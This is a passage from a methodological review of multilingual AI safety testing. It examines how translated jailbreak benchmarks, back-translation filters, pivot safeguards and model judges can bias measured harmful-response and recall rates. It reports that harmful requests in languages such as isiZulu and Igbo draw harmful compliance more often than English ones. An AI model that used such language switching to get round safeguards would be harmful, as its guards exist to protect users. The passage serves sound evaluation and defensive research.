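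The two conditions also differ in other ways. The automated percentages are consistent with 55 conversations with each of seven models, while the speakers talked to only three models. Those three did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave the fewest harmful responses to the scripts. The speakers also decided for themselves whether a conversation had become harmful. These differences could have raised the human rates in every language, including English.

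The headline increase of 16 points, from 59.8% to 75.8%, is also calculated inconsistently. The 59.8% is a simple average of the five languages, but the simple average of the human rates is 72.1%, which would make the increase 12.3 points. The paper's conclusion gives slightly different overall figures (59.5% and 77.1%).

The results do not rule out an effect of translation. The automated conversations in isiXhosa and isiZulu produced more irrelevant or nonsensical replies, which could be due to garbled prompts or to the model's weak command of the language. Marx and Dunaiski also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and harmful responses, but with only four translated languages, these cannot separate the effect of translation quality from that of the model's own ability in the language.

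Differences between speakers add more uncertainty. Success rates for individual isiZulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%, and there was only one Kiswahili speaker. A cleaner experiment would have speakers correct every message in the script and send the corrected script unchanged. Comparing the corrected script with the machine version would measure the effect of translation, and comparing it with free conversation would measure the effect of adaptation.

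The speakers' conversations could also help test pivot safeguards. Each speaker pursued the same goal as an English conversation but worded many of the later messages in response to the model, so these messages are closer to h(*x*) than a corrected translation is. The speakers had seen up to five of the English messages, which may have influenced their wording. Even so, running the same pivot on their messages and on the machine-translated scripts would test it on similar requests in two kinds of wording.

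### Back-translation filters

Before either experiment, Marx and Dunaiski applied a back-translation filter that kept 47 of about 315 MultiJail prompts and 55 of 537 conversations. The cutoff on each similarity measure was one standard deviation above the language's average, so it depended on how other translations into that language scored. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of items will pass on any one measure, whether the translations are good or bad. In the conversation data, the BLEU cutoff was between 0.60 and 0.64 for isiXhosa, isiZulu and Kiswahili, while the average Afrikaans score was 0.67. A prompt could therefore count as a high-quality isiXhosa translation with a score that would have been below average in Afrikaans.

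The filter is a crude but defensible way to remove badly damaged prompts when the test is for chatbots that read the original text. When the test is for a pivot safeguard, the filter selects the easiest prompts, because it discards any prompt *x* that differs too much from B(F(*x*)), the text that a pivot with the same translator would send to its guard model.

In the second invented example above, recall was 75.5% on the translated test and 85.25% on speakers' own wording. Filtering out every garbled prompt would raise recall on the translated test to 95%. The test would then overstate protection by almost ten points instead of understating it by the same amount, although the safeguard had not changed.

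The effect is strongest when the filter and the safeguard share a translator. A filter with a different back-translator still favours short, standard sentences that any system can translate, and it tends to remove the slang and ambiguous wording that translators are most likely to get wrong.

#### Filtering by safety label

*CultureGuard* (2025) describes a filter that back-translates each item and keeps it only if its English safety label stays the same. Because the filter compares labels instead of wording, a harmless change of wording doesn't remove an item. But a pivot safeguard also makes its decision by translating the item into English and labelling the result.

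A pivot built from the same back-translator and labelling model would catch every harmful item that passed this filter, because an item passes only if that model gives its back-translation the same label as the original. The filter would also favour pivots built from other components, though less strongly. CultureGuard reads prompts without translating them, so it benefits less directly. The filter would matter most if the data were used to compare a pivot with a guard like CultureGuard.

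#### Choosing a translator by back-translation

Testers can also use back-translation without discarding prompts. *Lost in Localization* (2025), which introduces a safety benchmark for Singapore, used it to compare translation models. Each model translated text from Singlish, a local variety of English, into Chinese, Malay or Tamil and then back under the same instructions. The paper then measured how similar the result was in meaning to the original.

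This keeps difficult items in the test, but it can reward a model for reversing its own unusual wording, as Frontull and Moser showed by pairing different translation models. The benchmark's makers also compared each translation directly with its source. Experts reviewed human and machine translations of example sentences and chose the ones that best preserved the meaning and harmful intent. Neither check requires translating the text back, so both can catch errors that a model makes in one direction and undoes in the other.

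A tester who uses back-translation to look for errors should therefore have a native speaker read any prompt with a low score, rather than delete it based on the score alone. If the tester must delete prompts, they can at least report the safeguard's recall on both the full and the filtered set.

### Checking with a second translator

Remaking the test with another translator addresses a different problem: whether a result depends on the translation system used. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* includes a simple version of this check. Its prompts were translated with the NLLB system, and the check kept only those for which two translators' versions reached a minimum score on chrF, which measures overlap in short runs of characters. The rate of unsafe answers in each language changed by at most 2.4 points.

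That is reassuring about gross errors, but the test was small. With 75 prompts per language, 2.4 points is fewer than two answers. The rates were only 6.7% to 10.7%, so a 2.4-point change would be a sizeable share of them. The paper calls the check partial and notes that one of its highest figures, for a subset of Yoruba prompts, is based on six machine-labelled answers that no Yoruba speaker has verified.

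Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, made a stronger check by having a different model retranslate some of their requests. They studied whether a model agrees to fetch a web page for a harmful request, using 296 requests in English and six other languages. Across ten models, the average rate of agreement was 46.9% in English and 67.4% in the other languages. They then ran four commercial models on new translations of all the Hindi and Igbo requests.

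| Increase over English, four commercial models | Original translations | New translations |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 34.2 points | 29.7 points |
| Hindi | 4.3 points | 1.0 points |

Changing the translator shifted the result by 4.5 points in Igbo and 3.3 in Hindi. The Igbo increase is large enough that this makes little difference, but most of the Hindi increase disappeared. With the new translations, the share of harmful answers after the models had fetched a page also fell from 65.2% to 59.9% in Hindi, but barely changed in Igbo. A difference of three or four points measured with a single translator might therefore disappear with another.

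Both translators were small GPT models from OpenAI. They may share training data and make some of the same mistakes, so the control probably understates how much the results depend on the translator. Agreement between translators doesn't show whether a native speaker would choose that wording or make that request.

None of the models in these two studies was a pivot safeguard. To adapt the check, a tester would keep the safeguard's back-translator fixed and build the test with several forward translators, including the safeguard's own. Consistently higher recall with the safeguard's own translator would suggest dependence between the forward and back translations.

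### Model judges where no author reads the language

Researchers increasingly use language models to compare a translation with its English source. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this for the Swahili and Amharic instructions in their test of agent guards, because neither of them reads those languages. Under a rule they set in advance, they accepted a translation if two models from different companies both rated it equivalent to the English. Otherwise they repaired it using a back-translation or rejected it.

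Each judge accepted 57 of the 58 Swahili instructions. In Amharic, one accepted 51 and the other 55. The authors repaired four Amharic instructions with errors such as "highly rated" for "highest-rated" and "lunch or dinner" for "both lunch and dinner". So model judges can find small changes in meaning. But one of these judges worked from its own back-translation, which can hide an error by correcting it or make a correct translation look wrong. A repair would then damage a correct Amharic sentence, and neither author could have noticed.

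*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a pilot for another guard model in which a language model judged whether translations of harmful prompts had kept their intent. This judge rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review and another automatic check had found accurate. A test built with it would have lost nearly all its harmful Amharic prompts. The instructions in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test were mostly ordinary office and travel tasks, so their judges' high acceptance rates may not carry over to threats or requests for illegal help.

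The result also depends on which model is the judge. GPT-4.1 accepted 93.9% of Nawal and colleagues' Igbo requests, GPT-4o accepted 86.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 74.0%. Gemini applied a stricter standard that counted partly preserved meaning as a failure, but it found the harmful intent intact in 93.6% of the requests. The team couldn't find suitable native speakers to validate the requests, so nobody knows which judge was most accurate.

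They made good use of these judgments by repeating the analysis on the 202 of 296 Igbo requests that all three judges had accepted, with the matching English requests as the baseline. Across the ten models, the increase over English fell from 27.5 to 23.3 points. In Swahili, where 263 requests remained, it stayed at 18.9. Poor translation, as far as these judges could detect it, therefore explains only a small part of the difference.

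#### Showing or hiding the English source

A judge that sees the English source may read its meaning into the translation. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* used Gemma 3 12B as a judge both with and without the source in view. With the source in view, Gemma judged that 99.6% of the translations in the collection preserved the intended meaning or the mathematical content. When it labelled the English and translated safety prompts separately, it labelled 6.7% of the prompts it had called harmful in English as benign in translation.

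Gemma also makes mistakes in English, so the 6.7% is not an error rate for the translations. Gemma matched the original dataset's labels for 88.7% of the English prompts and for 85.2% to 88.4% of the translations, depending on the language. The drop of up to 3.5 points is a better rough guide to how much translation changed the labels, though part of it may be because Gemma is weaker in some languages. Labels were stable for plainly harmful requests and changed more often in sets built around borderline cases.

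Having a model label the translation F(*x*) without seeing the source *x* is the automatic version of asking native speakers to do so. This method suits a test of safeguards because it checks the label, which every score depends on. Comparing the source and translation side by side is better at finding a missing condition or a changed name that leaves the label the same. The two methods will also disagree about a translation that is faithful but no longer sounds like a threat.

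Simpler checks catch errors that a judge of meaning may miss. In the same study, 1.2% of the supposedly translated items were still in English, including 3.6% of the short questions in one set. A pivot safeguard would pass such an item to its guard model without translating it, so leftover English makes the test easier for the safeguard. HaloGuard's developers found the opposite problem, in which a translator had produced a refusal in Swahili and their pipeline stored it as a translation. A search for English refusal phrases had missed it. They now compare the meaning of each output with known refusals, which works across languages.

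### Using a small amount of speakers' time

Many projects can afford to have a speaker read only a sample of the prompts. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used prompts translated by Google. A human annotator proofread 100 randomly chosen prompts in each language, and average agreement was about 97%. The paper presents this as confirmation that the translations are reliable.

If three of 100 sampled translations in a language are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 1% to 8.5%. The speakers who read all of MultiJail rated 4.2% of the translations as poor or unintelligible, so a benchmark with as many bad translations could easily pass such a check. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how common errors are, but checking only a sample leaves most of the bad prompts in the test.

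Automatic signals can direct a speaker to suspicious translations. In the MultiJail data, reading only the 50 translations with the largest gaps, about 5% of the total, would have found six of the 40 poor ones and missed the other 34. That is still three times as many as a random 50 would have found. Labels that change in translation and disagreements between translators could flag others, but a tester also needs the random sample to estimate how many errors these signals miss.

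Native speakers should label the translated prompts before seeing the English originals, then compare the two. The tester can also ask them how they would have worded each request and compare their wording with the machine translation.
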